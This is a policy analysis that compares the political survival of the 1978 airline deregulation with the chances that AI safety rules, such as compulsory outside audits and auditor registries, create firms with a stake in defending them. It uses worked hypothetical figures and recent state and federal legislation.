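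The difficulty of passing laws is a less persuasive explanation than it first appears. Congress passed the 2001 aid in days and the refund requirement within weeks. The safety bills are a better example of delay. The Senate passed one unanimously in December 2025, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House. The House then passed its own version in April by 396 to 10, and the two chambers were still negotiating in July (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* reported that Senator Ted Cruz had announced a deal by mid-November. If Congress takes this long over something almost everyone supports, a contested bill to regulate fares would have little chance. But bills to re-regulate have usually stalled at the start rather than near the end. Supporters may not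 have thought them worth the effort, which is hard to tell apart from a lack of interest.

How well the airlines were performing explains much of when people called for regulation. Complaints grew with the delays of 1987, the losses of the early 1990s and the fuel prices of 2008 and 2026, and senators from places with poor service were among the most critical. Passengers now seem reasonably content. In a January 2026 survey paid for by Airlines for America, 72 percent of people who had flown the year before were satisfied with their trips. An independent satisfaction index rose from 62 out of 100 in 2008 to 74 in 2025. But Congress also did not re-regulate in 1992, when many travelers thought deregulation had failed.

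A belief in markets best explains what the critics asked for. The 1993 commission was required to seek a competitive industry, and in 2026 the two parties disagreed about which policy would have produced more competition. Even Sitaraman's preferred option would still have airlines compete. But a committee's majority chooses most of its witnesses, and in June 2026 one of the witnesses was the industry's chief lobbyist. Congress has also subsidized flights to small towns and rescued airlines despite this belief.

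Politicians' belief that competition lowers fares is hard to separate from the interests of the firms that promote it. If most large airlines wanted closed routes and fixed fares, they would probably find economists and members of Congress to make the case, as they did before 1978. Attempts to bring regulation back most likely failed because most politicians hold this belief and no well-funded industry group is trying to change their minds. These two causes reinforce each other. The abolition of the Board also matters, because anyone who disagrees has to win the argument in Congress.

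### Procurement reform

In the 1990s the federal government loosened its purchasing rules so that officials could look for good value instead of mainly trying to avoid fraud and favoritism. Patashnik compares this reform with airline deregulation, and Kelman summarizes the comparison in *How to sustain reforms*. Kelman had led the procurement reform himself, and he agreed with Patashnik's judgment of it.

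Procurement reform had some of the same protections. It closed a forum where losing bidders for computer contracts could challenge the result. It also won over many career officials and brought in technology companies that had not sold to the government before. But the old interest groups survived, including the lawyers who handled bid protests, and members of Congress could still get attention by exposing scandals. Patashnik thought the reform might be "smothered," meaning it would remain law while new rules defeated its purpose.

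New defenders and a closed institution were therefore not enough. In Kelman's summary, airline deregulation was safer from reversal because it bankrupted the airlines that had gained most from regulation. This is true of Braniff, but American and Delta also opposed the reform and are now two of the largest airlines in the country. Their interests changed, but under almost any rules, lawyers who earn fees from bid protests will want more grounds to challenge contracts.

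### Could deregulation undermine itself?

In 2015 the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver argued that scholars had paid too much attention to policies that strengthen their own support and too little to self-undermining feedback, in which a policy weakens its own support. They described three ways this can happen. The policy may impose losses that organized groups did not expect. Politicians may draw voters' attention to those losses, which people tend to feel more strongly than gains. Experience with the policy may also help experts and officials develop new alternatives.

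All three have happened to airline deregulation to some extent. Competition has put most of the airlines that depended on open entry out of business, and mergers have left four companies with most of the market. Rural senators complained about lost flights, and Democrats now campaign against fees and high fares. Sitaraman's proposals give critics something more specific to support than a return to the 1938 system of regulation.

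So far these pressures have mostly led to demands for more competition or better treatment of passengers, which can be met without giving up open routes and free pricing. This may protect the 1978 Act by giving dissatisfied voters something short of repeal. But if consumer rules keep failing in court or disappear with each new administration, some of their supporters may decide that only stronger regulation will last.

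Re-regulation could still be politically possible. The government required airlines to keep serving cities in 2020, and in 2026 it persuaded them to cap fares and offered to take 90 percent of Spirit. These were emergency measures, and none of them closed a route to competitors. Permanent regulation would probably require a crisis that also hit the large airlines, so that they would accept fare controls in return for protection from newcomers. That seems unlikely now, but in 1976 Michael Levine, who knew the industry as well as almost anyone, did not expect Congress to deregulate it.

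## What an AI safety rule would need in order to create firms that depend on it

Airlines protected the 1978 Act mostly by not asking Congress to undo it, because open routes and free pricing had become part of how they made money. An AI safety rule might gain similar protection if repeal would cost some firms a large share of their value. The airline case suggests five conditions:

- Some firms earn income that exists only under the rule, as People Express did.
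- Firms have made investments they could not recover after repeal, such as the established airlines' hubs and pricing systems.
- These firms are able to organize, and have money to spend.
- The rule's opponents disagree with one another, as the trunk airlines did once United changed sides.
- No agency can quietly undo the rule, as the Civil Aeronautics Board might have if it had kept its powers.

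These conditions come mainly from one reform, and they explain only part of its survival. Congress left the Act alone in the early 1990s even though most of the new airlines had already failed.

### How a safety rule differs from deregulation

The 1978 Act removed a restraint on companies, whereas a safety rule adds one. The airlines that gained from the Act earned their money from millions of travelers who wanted to fly. A firm that checks AI systems would usually earn its money from frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), which might prefer not to buy the service at all. A developer that provides half of an auditor's income can also threaten the auditor in a way that no single passenger could threaten Southwest.

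The benefits of AI safety rules are also harder to see than those of airline deregulation. Travelers knew what they had paid for a ticket, but if an audit leads a developer to fix a dangerous flaw, nobody sees the accident that would have followed. The public may not even learn about the flaw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, though several of its authors work for organizations that test AI models and so have an interest in the subject. A legislator who voted to end AI audits might hear no complaints for years, while one who voted to raise air fares could expect them within weeks.

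The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened the rules for banks after the financial crisis, is a closer parallel to AI safety rules than airline deregulation is. Patashnik and Zelizer judged its benefits too diffuse and long-term for voters to rely on them. The costs to banks were immediate, and 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on the law in the first three months of 2011. By September 2013, 280 deadlines for writing the law's detailed rules had passed, and regulators had missed 61 percent of them. Patashnik and Zelizer thought the banks wanted the law diluted rather than repealed, because some government oversight gave them cover. For the same reason, AI developers might come to prefer weak audit requirements to none.

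Deregulation also needed little upkeep because a policy of leaving fares alone does not go out of date, whereas AI rules do. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They give the example of early rules that covered only models whose initial training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers now rely more on later stages of training and on computing used while a model answers, which such a threshold does not count. If Congress had made that threshold very hard to change, firms that earned money by measuring initial training would have had a reason to defend it after it stopped being useful. But an agency that can update a rule can usually weaken it too, so a rule that is easy to revise cannot fully meet the last of the five conditions.

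### A safety inspector in New Hampshire

A recent dispute over car inspections shows what a firm can do to save a safety rule it depends on. New Hampshire required drivers to have their cars' safety and emissions equipment checked every year. A subsidiary of Gordon-Darby, a Kentucky company, had helped run the program since it began. The subsidiary's only income was a fee that inspection stations paid for each test, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire in *Gordon-Darby Holdings, Inc. v. NH Department of Safety, Commissioner et al* (2026).

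In June 2025 the governor signed a law abolishing the inspections from the end of January 2026. Gordon-Darby said it would lose at least $4.1 million in fees that year and have to close its New Hampshire operations, according to NHJournal's *Judge Throws Wrench in Inspection Repeal, NHGOP Hits the Gas*. The subsidiary's dependence on the rule, D, was therefore close to 1, though the parent company had other clients.

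Gordon-Darby sued. Federal law required the state to keep its inspections until the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to end them, and in January a judge ordered the state to continue. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that an appeals court suspended the order on 30 April because it found that the company had probably not properly alleged a violation. The company dropped the case a week later. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the company said it could now easily fix its allegation because the state had stopped inspecting cars and was clearly breaking federal law.

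The company had a strong motive and a plausible legal argument, but drivers presumably ended up paying the charge it was defending, so they had little reason to help. Its income also began to shrink before the repeal took effect. In November 2025, when inspections were still compulsory, stations carried out 33 percent fewer than a year earlier. An AI auditor could lose income in the same way if developers expected repeal and put off their next audit.

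### Who would earn from four kinds of rule

| Measure | Who would earn from it | Who would pay | What the earners would lose on repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside audits | Auditors and testing firms | Developers | Most of their audit fees |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, and any auditors they hire | Developers, through premiums | Profit on the premiums, though also the risk of huge claims |
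| Certification required by buyers | Certifiers, and developers that already have a certificate | Developers, and buyers through higher prices | Fees, and a market closed to uncertified rivals |
| Verification built into chips | Chip designers, and firms that check the chips' records | Companies that buy chips | Checking fees, and the money spent on design |

If a rule required audits, auditors' income would clearly depend on it. They would have less unrecoverable investment, because their main asset is skilled staff, whom developers would probably be glad to hire. Auditors can organize to some extent, as eight groups did in December 2025 when they founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialized nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI, and US tax law limits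 how much charities can lobby. Developers might disagree with each other about audits, since the largest could afford them most easily. An agency that set the scope of each audit could reduce the auditors' work without repealing the rule.

**Insurance and liability.** Insurers are rich and have long experience of lobbying, but AI would be a small part of most insurers' business, so their D would be low. Some may not even want the business, since Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their policies. If insurance were compulsory, developers facing different risks might disagree about how much coverage to require, and a regulator could quietly lower the minimum. Liability without compulsory insurance would give lawyers a reason to defend the rule, much as bid protests did in government purchasing, though the lawyers would earn most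 of their money after something had gone wrong.

**Certification** comes closest to the airline case because some developers would gain from it. If hospitals or defense ministries bought only certified systems, a certified developer could sell to customers that its uncertified rivals could not reach. It would have spent money to qualify, and it could afford lobbyists. Certification would divide the developers, but those in favor might care more about keeping out newcomers than about safety, and would probably prefer a standard they already met. Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into government purchasing, especially for health and defense. Such requirements may be easy to undo, however, because officials can often waive or rewrite them without a new law, and private buyers can drop theirs.

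**Chips.** A chip could record how its owner used it, so that an inspector could check, for example, how much computing a developer says it used to train a model. Designing such a chip would take years, and the designer could not recover the cost if the rule ended. But a large chip company could still sell chips without the feature, so its D would be small, or negative if the feature put off customers. A specialist firm that checked the records would depend on the rule much more. The few companies that design advanced chips could organize easily, though perhaps against the rule. Chips already in use would keep the feature after repeal, which would make the rule easier to restore, but an agency could weaken the rule just by not checking the records. Hardware also changes slowly, so a chip built to measure one stage of training might miss the stage that mattered a few years later.

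### A hypothetical market for audits

All the numbers in this example are invented. A law requires ten frontier developers to buy an outside audit every year, for $20 million each. Five auditors share the work equally, so each has two clients and earns $40 million a year from these audits. Other work brings in another $10 million per auditor, for a total of $50 million.

If Congress repealed the law, developers might still buy some audits to reassure customers. If they kept buying a quarter of the audits, each auditor's income would fall to $20 million. If a firm's value is proportional to its income, D is (50 − 20) / 50, or 0.6. For an auditor with no other work and no voluntary clients, D would be 1.

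The auditors would depend on the law much more than most airlines now depend on the 1978 Act, but they would have far less money to spend defending it. Developers would bear the full cost of audit fees, while auditors would spend most of that money on staff. If auditors kept 10 percent of their income as profit, they would make 10 cents for every dollar developers paid them.

| | Five auditors together | Ten developers together |
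|---|---|---|
| Audit fees under the law | Receive $200 million | Pay $200 million |
| Audit fees after repeal | Receive $50 million | Pay $50 million |
| Yearly change in profit after repeal | −$15 million | +$150 million |
| The same, if each audit also costs the developer $40 million in delays | −$15 million | +$450 million |

The developers would have ten times as much at stake as the auditors counting only fees, and thirty times as much counting delays too. The auditors' employees would also have their wages at stake, but many could find jobs with the developers.

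The developers might not act together. A $20 million audit would cost a developer with $20 billion in revenue 0.1 percent of that revenue, but it would cost one with $200 million 10 percent. The largest developers might tolerate a law that was harder on their smaller competitors. The auditors would also have the advantage of defending an existing law, as supporters of the 1978 Act did.

A more serious problem is that each auditor would also depend on its clients. Losing one would cost it $20 million, or 40 percent of its income. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing that client by 25 percentage points, the expected loss would be $5 million. If the law had a 5 percent chance of repeal in a given year, the expected loss would be only $1.5 million. The auditor would have more reason to please its client than to protect the law, and it might hesitate to lobby against the companies that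 paid it.

The auditors' profits also wouldn't depend on the audits being good. At a price of $20 million and a 10 percent margin, a thorough audit costs $18 million to carry out and leaves $2 million in profit. A superficial audit sold at the same price but costing $12 million would leave $8 million. The auditors might therefore defend the requirement to buy audits while supporting weaker standards for them, and the developers would probably agree.

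Changing who pays the auditors would help with some of this. Brundage and colleagues compare the danger with the "rubber stamping" in financial audits before the 2008 crisis. They list several other ways to pay for audits, including payment by insurers, a levy on the industry, and a fund run by the regulator. In the example, each developer could pay its $20 million into a fund, which would then assign the auditors. A developer could no longer fire an auditor for a harsh report, and the auditors would depend on the law and the fund instead of on two clients. But whoever ran the fund could cut the auditors' income without repealing the law. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one of these models, because there is little evidence yet on how well they work.

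The example also assumes that enough auditors exist. $200 million, minus the auditors' profit, would pay for about 450 people at $400,000 each, which is probably about as many as the specialized nonprofits and government institutes employed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. If the law took effect before auditors could hire and train that many people, the audits might be poor and give the law's opponents something to complain about.

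### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose creating an industry of private regulators, an idea they outlined in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They argue that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI in detail, and that the public has no say in standards the industry writes for itself. Although their design is not meant to protect a law from repeal, it would also produce firms that depend on regulation. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the developers the proposal would cover.

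In this system, the government decides what result it wants and licenses private firms that can show they achieve it. Developers must hire one of these firms but can choose among them and switch. The firms compete on cost and convenience, while the government is supposed to hold them all to the same standard by suspending or revoking the licenses of those that fall short.

Hadfield and Clark's main example is the risk that someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which tries to make a model do harmful things to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would decide which companies' tests gave enough confidence that terrorists could not get help from a model in making such a weapon. The experts would raise or refine their requirements as they learned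 more.

This deals with part of the revision problem, because the law would fix the goal and the duty to hire a licensed firm, while the tests could change without a vote in Congress. Investors could also fund testing technology that would lose much of its value without the law. Hadfield and Clark want to attract this kind of investment because they think governments are bad at developing such technology themselves.

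The private regulators would still sell their services to the companies they regulate, and Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the two might cooperate to evade the government's goals. They point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as cases in which the government did too little to supervise the firms it relied on. They expect supervision to be easier when a government watches perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. But there are far fewer than a thousand frontier developers, and Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers could not support a competitive market. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of regulatory markets, also raises the question of whether start-up regulators would last or be bought by AI companies.

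The licensing agency would be another weak point. Without changing the law, a new administration could appoint experts who accepted easier tests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would become a "legal chokepoint" where powerful professions could lobby for rules that protected them from competition, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI system's work. By the same reasoning, developers could lobby the agency to relax necessary rules.

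Hadfield and Clark also want the private regulators to work in many countries, which would make each firm less dependent on any one government. A firm that earned equal amounts in three countries would lose a third of its income if one of them repealed its law, so its D there would be about 0.33. It would have less reason to fight the repeal than a firm that worked only in that country, but it could use income from the other two countries to pay for the fight.

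### When a rule organizes its opponents

Policies can also create enemies, which is the subject of *Countermobilization* (Patashnik 2023). According to a review by SoRelle (2025), the book argues that opponents of a new policy need a motive (usually the belief that they will lose something substantial), the means to keep up a campaign, and an opportunity. American politics provides many opportunities, because a group that fails with one set of officials can try another. Frontier developers would have all three, because an audit law would impose concentrated costs on a few rich companies, which could go to Congress, the courts, the states or the agency in charge.

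Ordinary people may also oppose a rule if they notice its burden. Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, mentions a federal rule of the 1970s that new cars must not start until the driver had buckled up. Drivers noticed the inconvenience every time they got into the car, but most of them would never have suffered the injury it was meant to prevent. An AI rule that made a popular product slower, or made it refuse more requests, might annoy users in the same way. Audits would be less likely to annoy them, because most users would never know about them.

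Patashnik counted 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that mentioned a backlash over domestic policy. The years 2016, 2017 and 2019 were among the five with the most articles. The count may partly reflect journalists' growing fondness for the word, but he also gives reasons to expect more backlash, including closer elections and more polarized parties. When power changes hands often, the losers have good reason to keep fighting after a law passes.

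SoRelle thinks Patashnik's definition of backlash may be too broad because it includes interest groups that are only trying to avoid a loss. She suggests a narrower definition that centers on groups that feel their status is threatened. Under that definition, developers lobbying against an audit fee would be engaged in ordinary politics, and they might settle for a lower fee or a longer deadline. People who thought a rule insulted them or their way of life would be less likely to accept such a compromise.

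Lawmakers could try to avoid opposition by starting small. The article *Limiting Policy Backlash* suggests making some programs more progressive only after they are established. An AI law could similarly begin with cheap, limited audits and expand them later. But Patashnik and Zelizer found that policies are easier to entrench when they deliver benefits quickly, as Medicare did by starting within about a year of its passage. If the audits in the example began at $2 million per developer, each auditor would receive only $4 million a year. Developers would have little reason to fight the law, but auditors would have little money to defend it, and raising the fee to $20 million later would provoke the opposition lawmakers had tried to avoid.

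## Firms that already earn from AI safety rules, and whether they defend them

The last section used an imaginary audit law, but in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. AI assurance firms test, audit or certify AI systems or their developers. No developer has to buy an audit until 2028, so these firms still get most of their money from grants, investment and customers who hire them by choice. It is early to judge whether they will defend laws that bring them business. But governments have already dropped, delayed or tried to override several AI rules, and in some of these cases assurance firms stood to lose future work.

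### What developers have to buy

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside work it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start on 1 January 2028 | One audit a year for each large frontier developer |
| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026; criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | None |
| California AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September 2026; registry due by 1 January 2029 | None, but only registered auditors may sell certain audits from then on |
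| EU AI Act | In force, with high-risk duties delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Outside certification of some high-risk systems |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | None by law |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A House bill that one of its sponsors is rewriting | Depends on the final text |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The computing threshold counts later rounds of training as well as the first, which deals with part of the problem that Brundage and colleagues described, but it leaves out the computing a model uses while answering.

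Each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The auditor, who has access to unredacted documents, checks whether the company has done so and reports on the company's internal controls. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover but does not set a maximum level of risk. A developer could therefore write a weak framework, follow it and pass the audit.

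The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to pay for audits, both supported it.

The law's small fines may limit how much auditors can charge. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In the last section's example, each audit cost $20 million. A developer that skipped five would save $100 million and, if each missed audit counted as one violation, pay at most $13 million in fines. A large company would probably comply anyway to avoid the publicity. But if developers refused to pay more than $3 million for an audit, ten audits a year would bring auditors $30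 million, compared with $200 million in the example.

Illinois gave its auditors some protection from a weaker federal rule. A developer can satisfy the state by following a federal rule, but only if that rule also requires independent audits that are roughly as strict. State officials can't accept federal guidance that leaves audits out. Congress could still override the whole law.

Under California's SB 813, a state agency will decide which AI auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations." No developer has to use one, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the system as voluntary. The law does give developers one reason to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the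 case.

AB 1405, which the governor signed on the same day, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, unregistered auditors may not sell the audits the law covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Officials estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If fifty auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but an auditor with ten employees might leave the market.

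The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a company can sell a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. Most companies can assess their own systems, which limits the market for outside certifiers. These certifiers mainly handle some biometric systems and products that already needed certification, such as medical devices. Frontier models come under separate rules. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 commits developers to using independent evaluators in many cases, unless they have looked for a qualified one and found none.

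The White House accord gives auditors even less security. A company that signed it could later drop its outside auditor without breaking the law, although it would be breaking a promise. The auditor would lose the work even if Congress repealed nothing.

### Who does the work now

| Supplier | Published figures | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $17 million grant in 2024 | Donors |
| Irregular | $80 million investment in 2025 | Investors, and developers including OpenAI and Anthropic |
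| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | $15 million investment in 2025 | Investors, and companies that want insurance or certification |
| All UK suppliers of AI assurance | 524 firms and about 12,600 employees in 2024 | Mostly business customers |

METR is a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do on their own. Developers have given it access to their models and free computing, but it does not take payment from them for evaluations. Repealing an audit law would therefore cost it very little, so its dependence on the law, D, would be close to 0. METR might still defend such a law because its staff believe in it.

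Irregular tests models for security risks and sells its services to developers. Investors reportedly valued it at $450 million in 2025, before any US law required a developer to hire an outside auditor. Suppose it won a third of the $30 million Illinois market, kept 10 percent of that revenue as profit, and investors valued this new business at twenty times its profit. The law would then account for $20 million of the company's value, so its D would be about 0.04. That may be too high, because a company that already sells to developers may have trouble qualifying as an independent auditor.

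Insurers also sell to customers who buy voluntarily. Munich Re, one of the world's largest insurers of other insurance companies, has covered failures of AI systems since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), along with a certificate that businesses can show to customers. Neither company needs a safety law to find buyers, though a law that made developers liable for more kinds of harm would probably increase demand.

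The British figures also suggest that a sizeable market can grow without compulsory audits of frontier models, which the UK does not have. The UK government estimated that assurance firms added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024 and that the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialized in AI assurance. Some customers were probably trying to comply with older laws, such as data protection law, so not all of this spending was voluntary. But little of it would disappear if a government repealed a rule on frontier AI.

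Firms that specialize in AI safety may not get much of the compulsory audit work in Illinois either. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," which accountants know well. California's AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. A firm such as Deloitte could offer both kinds of expertise by hiring safety researchers. But Deloitte earns about $70 billion a year, and the whole $30 million Illinois market would be less than 0.05 percent of its revenue, so it would have little reason to defend the audit law even though it could easily afford to.

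### Supporting rules for auditors

Some assurance firms have lobbied, mostly for rules about their own profession. In the spring of 2025, BABL AI, which sells AI audits, publicly backed AB 1405, a California bill to create a state registry of AI auditors (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*, on the company's website). The registry could make BABL AI's reports more credible and keep out careless competitors, but it could also keep out cheaper ones. The firm's support therefore shows only that it will lobby for something useful to itself, as low-cost carriers did when they requested airport slots.

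The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists the groups that had registered a position on the bill by July. Supporters included Eticas, which audits algorithms, and Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill. METR, Irregular and the insurers were not on the list. Most of the best-known organizations that check AI systems did not register a position, even though the bill was about who may do that checking. But this is only one list, the bill never required anyone to buy an audit, and these organizations may have made their views known elsewhere.

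Groups representing the auditors' customers objected to AB 1405. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it. In a joint letter, the two groups and their allies called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards and resources. There is some truth in this, but few firms will train auditors before a law requires audits, and opponents can cite the lack of auditors as a reason not to pass such a law.

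Both California bills became law, but in weaker form. The July version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The chamber objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI, and the final law has no commission. AB 1405 lost a rule that would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within a year of auditing it. It's hard to tell how much the auditors' support mattered, because foundations and safety groups also supported SB 813.

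California legislators had already removed audit requirements from several other bills. Early versions of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, and of a bill on AI in health care would have required a yearly outside audit. A law on companion chatbots also began with a requirement for regular audits. According to the committee, California had not enacted any AI audit requirement by July 2026, so any auditors who wanted one had not succeeded, even in the state where most frontier developers are based.

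### When Washington and Brussels changed course

In October 2024, more than sixty companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Microsoft, asked Congress to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent by law. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, tested models with developers' agreement and worked on standards. OpenAI and Microsoft did not earn money from its tests, but they had cooperated with it and preferred to deal with a single federal body. Congress did not act that year. In June 2025, the department renamed the institute and reduced its focus on safety, but kept it open.

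President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, on his first day in office in January 2025. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to send the government their safety test results, but it hadn't required them to hire outside firms to run the tests. No assurance firm had a contract that depended on the order, so its repeal cost these firms little income, and they do not seem to have campaigned to keep it.

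Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to take effect. The old law would have required companies to assess high-risk systems for discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued, but the legislature acted before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected that the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements." Some consultants must have hoped to carry out the assessments, but they had not yet earned anything from the law, and uncertain future business is a weak reason to lobby.

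The EU's delay followed a similar pattern. Its Omnibus of July 2026, a package of changes to digital laws, delayed the duties for most high-risk systems by sixteen months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were late. Certifiers lost work they had expected, and companies that had prepared on time lost part of their head start. Neither group could prevent the delay. Few certifiers had much at stake, because most companies could assess their own systems.

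These cases suggest that audit laws are most vulnerable between passage and the first payment to auditors. Displaced airline workers faced the same gap after deregulation in 1978, while small towns began receiving subsidized flights immediately. Illinois left about eighteen months between the signing of SB 315 and the first audits, and Congress could override the law before any auditor is paid.

### The fight over preemption

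Congress can preempt, or override, state AI laws, but none of the attempts so far has become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

The proposal that matters most to auditors is a June 2026 draft by two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. But it would also have required large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year. If a federal audit cost the same as one in Illinois, auditors would have earned twice as much as under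 the Illinois law. A firm that cared only about its income might have welcomed losing that law.

The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including third-party audits. It's unclear whether it would have blocked Illinois's audits, which were already law but had not started. On 19 November, Trahan announced that she would change the bill to preserve stricter state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to this by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

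Other groups were much more visible than auditors in this fight. The National Governors Association asked Congress on 22 November to leave states with authority over AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center contested each of the administration's moves. On the other side, the Computer & Communications Industry Association claimed that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster use of AI. The association's own economist produced that estimate, using the association's own assumptions. Neither of Broadband Breakfast's accounts mentions auditors, but each profiles a single advocate and could easily have left out smaller players.

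Elections probably did more than any firm to change the bill. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan announced her revision about two weeks later. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Voters who are worried enough about AI may want someone to check it even if, as the last section suggested, they would not notice the benefits of an audit. However, data centers are a local issue, and the poll does not show that people would vote against a legislator for ending audits.

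AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants one national standard in place of state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. These figures leave out money that either side raised later in the campaign. If ten developers in Illinois each paid $3 million a year for audits, the auditors would have to spend more than four years of fees to match Leading the Future's $125 million.

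The strongest business support for compulsory audits has come from Anthropic, which would have to buy them. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. He wanted qualified outsiders to test large models for four kinds of risk, with the power to block the release of any that failed. A large developer may also favor such rules because they would cost its smaller rivals proportionally more.

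Amodei's proposal would create much more work for auditors than SB 315 would, but a developer can support it without depending on it. Anthropic could change its mind if the tests delayed its own models or if a competitor in another country did not have to take them. An auditor whose income came from the tests would have more to lose by opposing them.

### Who should pay the auditors?

At a Washington conference in December 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, said lawmakers there were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when AI developers choose and pay their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He thought the public strongly supported mandatory audits, but legislators did not want to expand the government to carry them out.

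Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. A developer that dislikes an honest report can still hire someone else the next year. To protect its secrets, it can also make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking, which could make a thorough audit slow and expensive. The auditor gives the report to the developer, which publishes a redacted copy. Because the law mainly requires auditors to check whether the developer followed its own framework, a tidy record of compliance can satisfy both sides while revealing little about the model.

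The House draft dealt with some of this by licensing auditors. A federal center would have set rules on conflicts of interest, received the audit results and revoked the licenses of firms that broke the rules. The auditors would also have judged whether a developer's framework was adequate, which Illinois does not ask its auditors to do. California's agency will also be able to suspend or end an auditor's designation. But a regulator can punish only the bad audits it finds, and it may hesitate to remove an auditor if there are few others. If five firms each audited two developers, removing one would leave two developers without an auditor, and the other four firms might not have the staff to take them on.

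If the public paid for audits, developers would no longer control the auditors' pay. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they would not depend on any one developer. Illinois could add the cost of audits to the fee it will charge large developers to cover the cost of running its law, and choose the auditors itself. The state would then have to compete with developers to hire officials who can tell a good AI auditor from a bad one.

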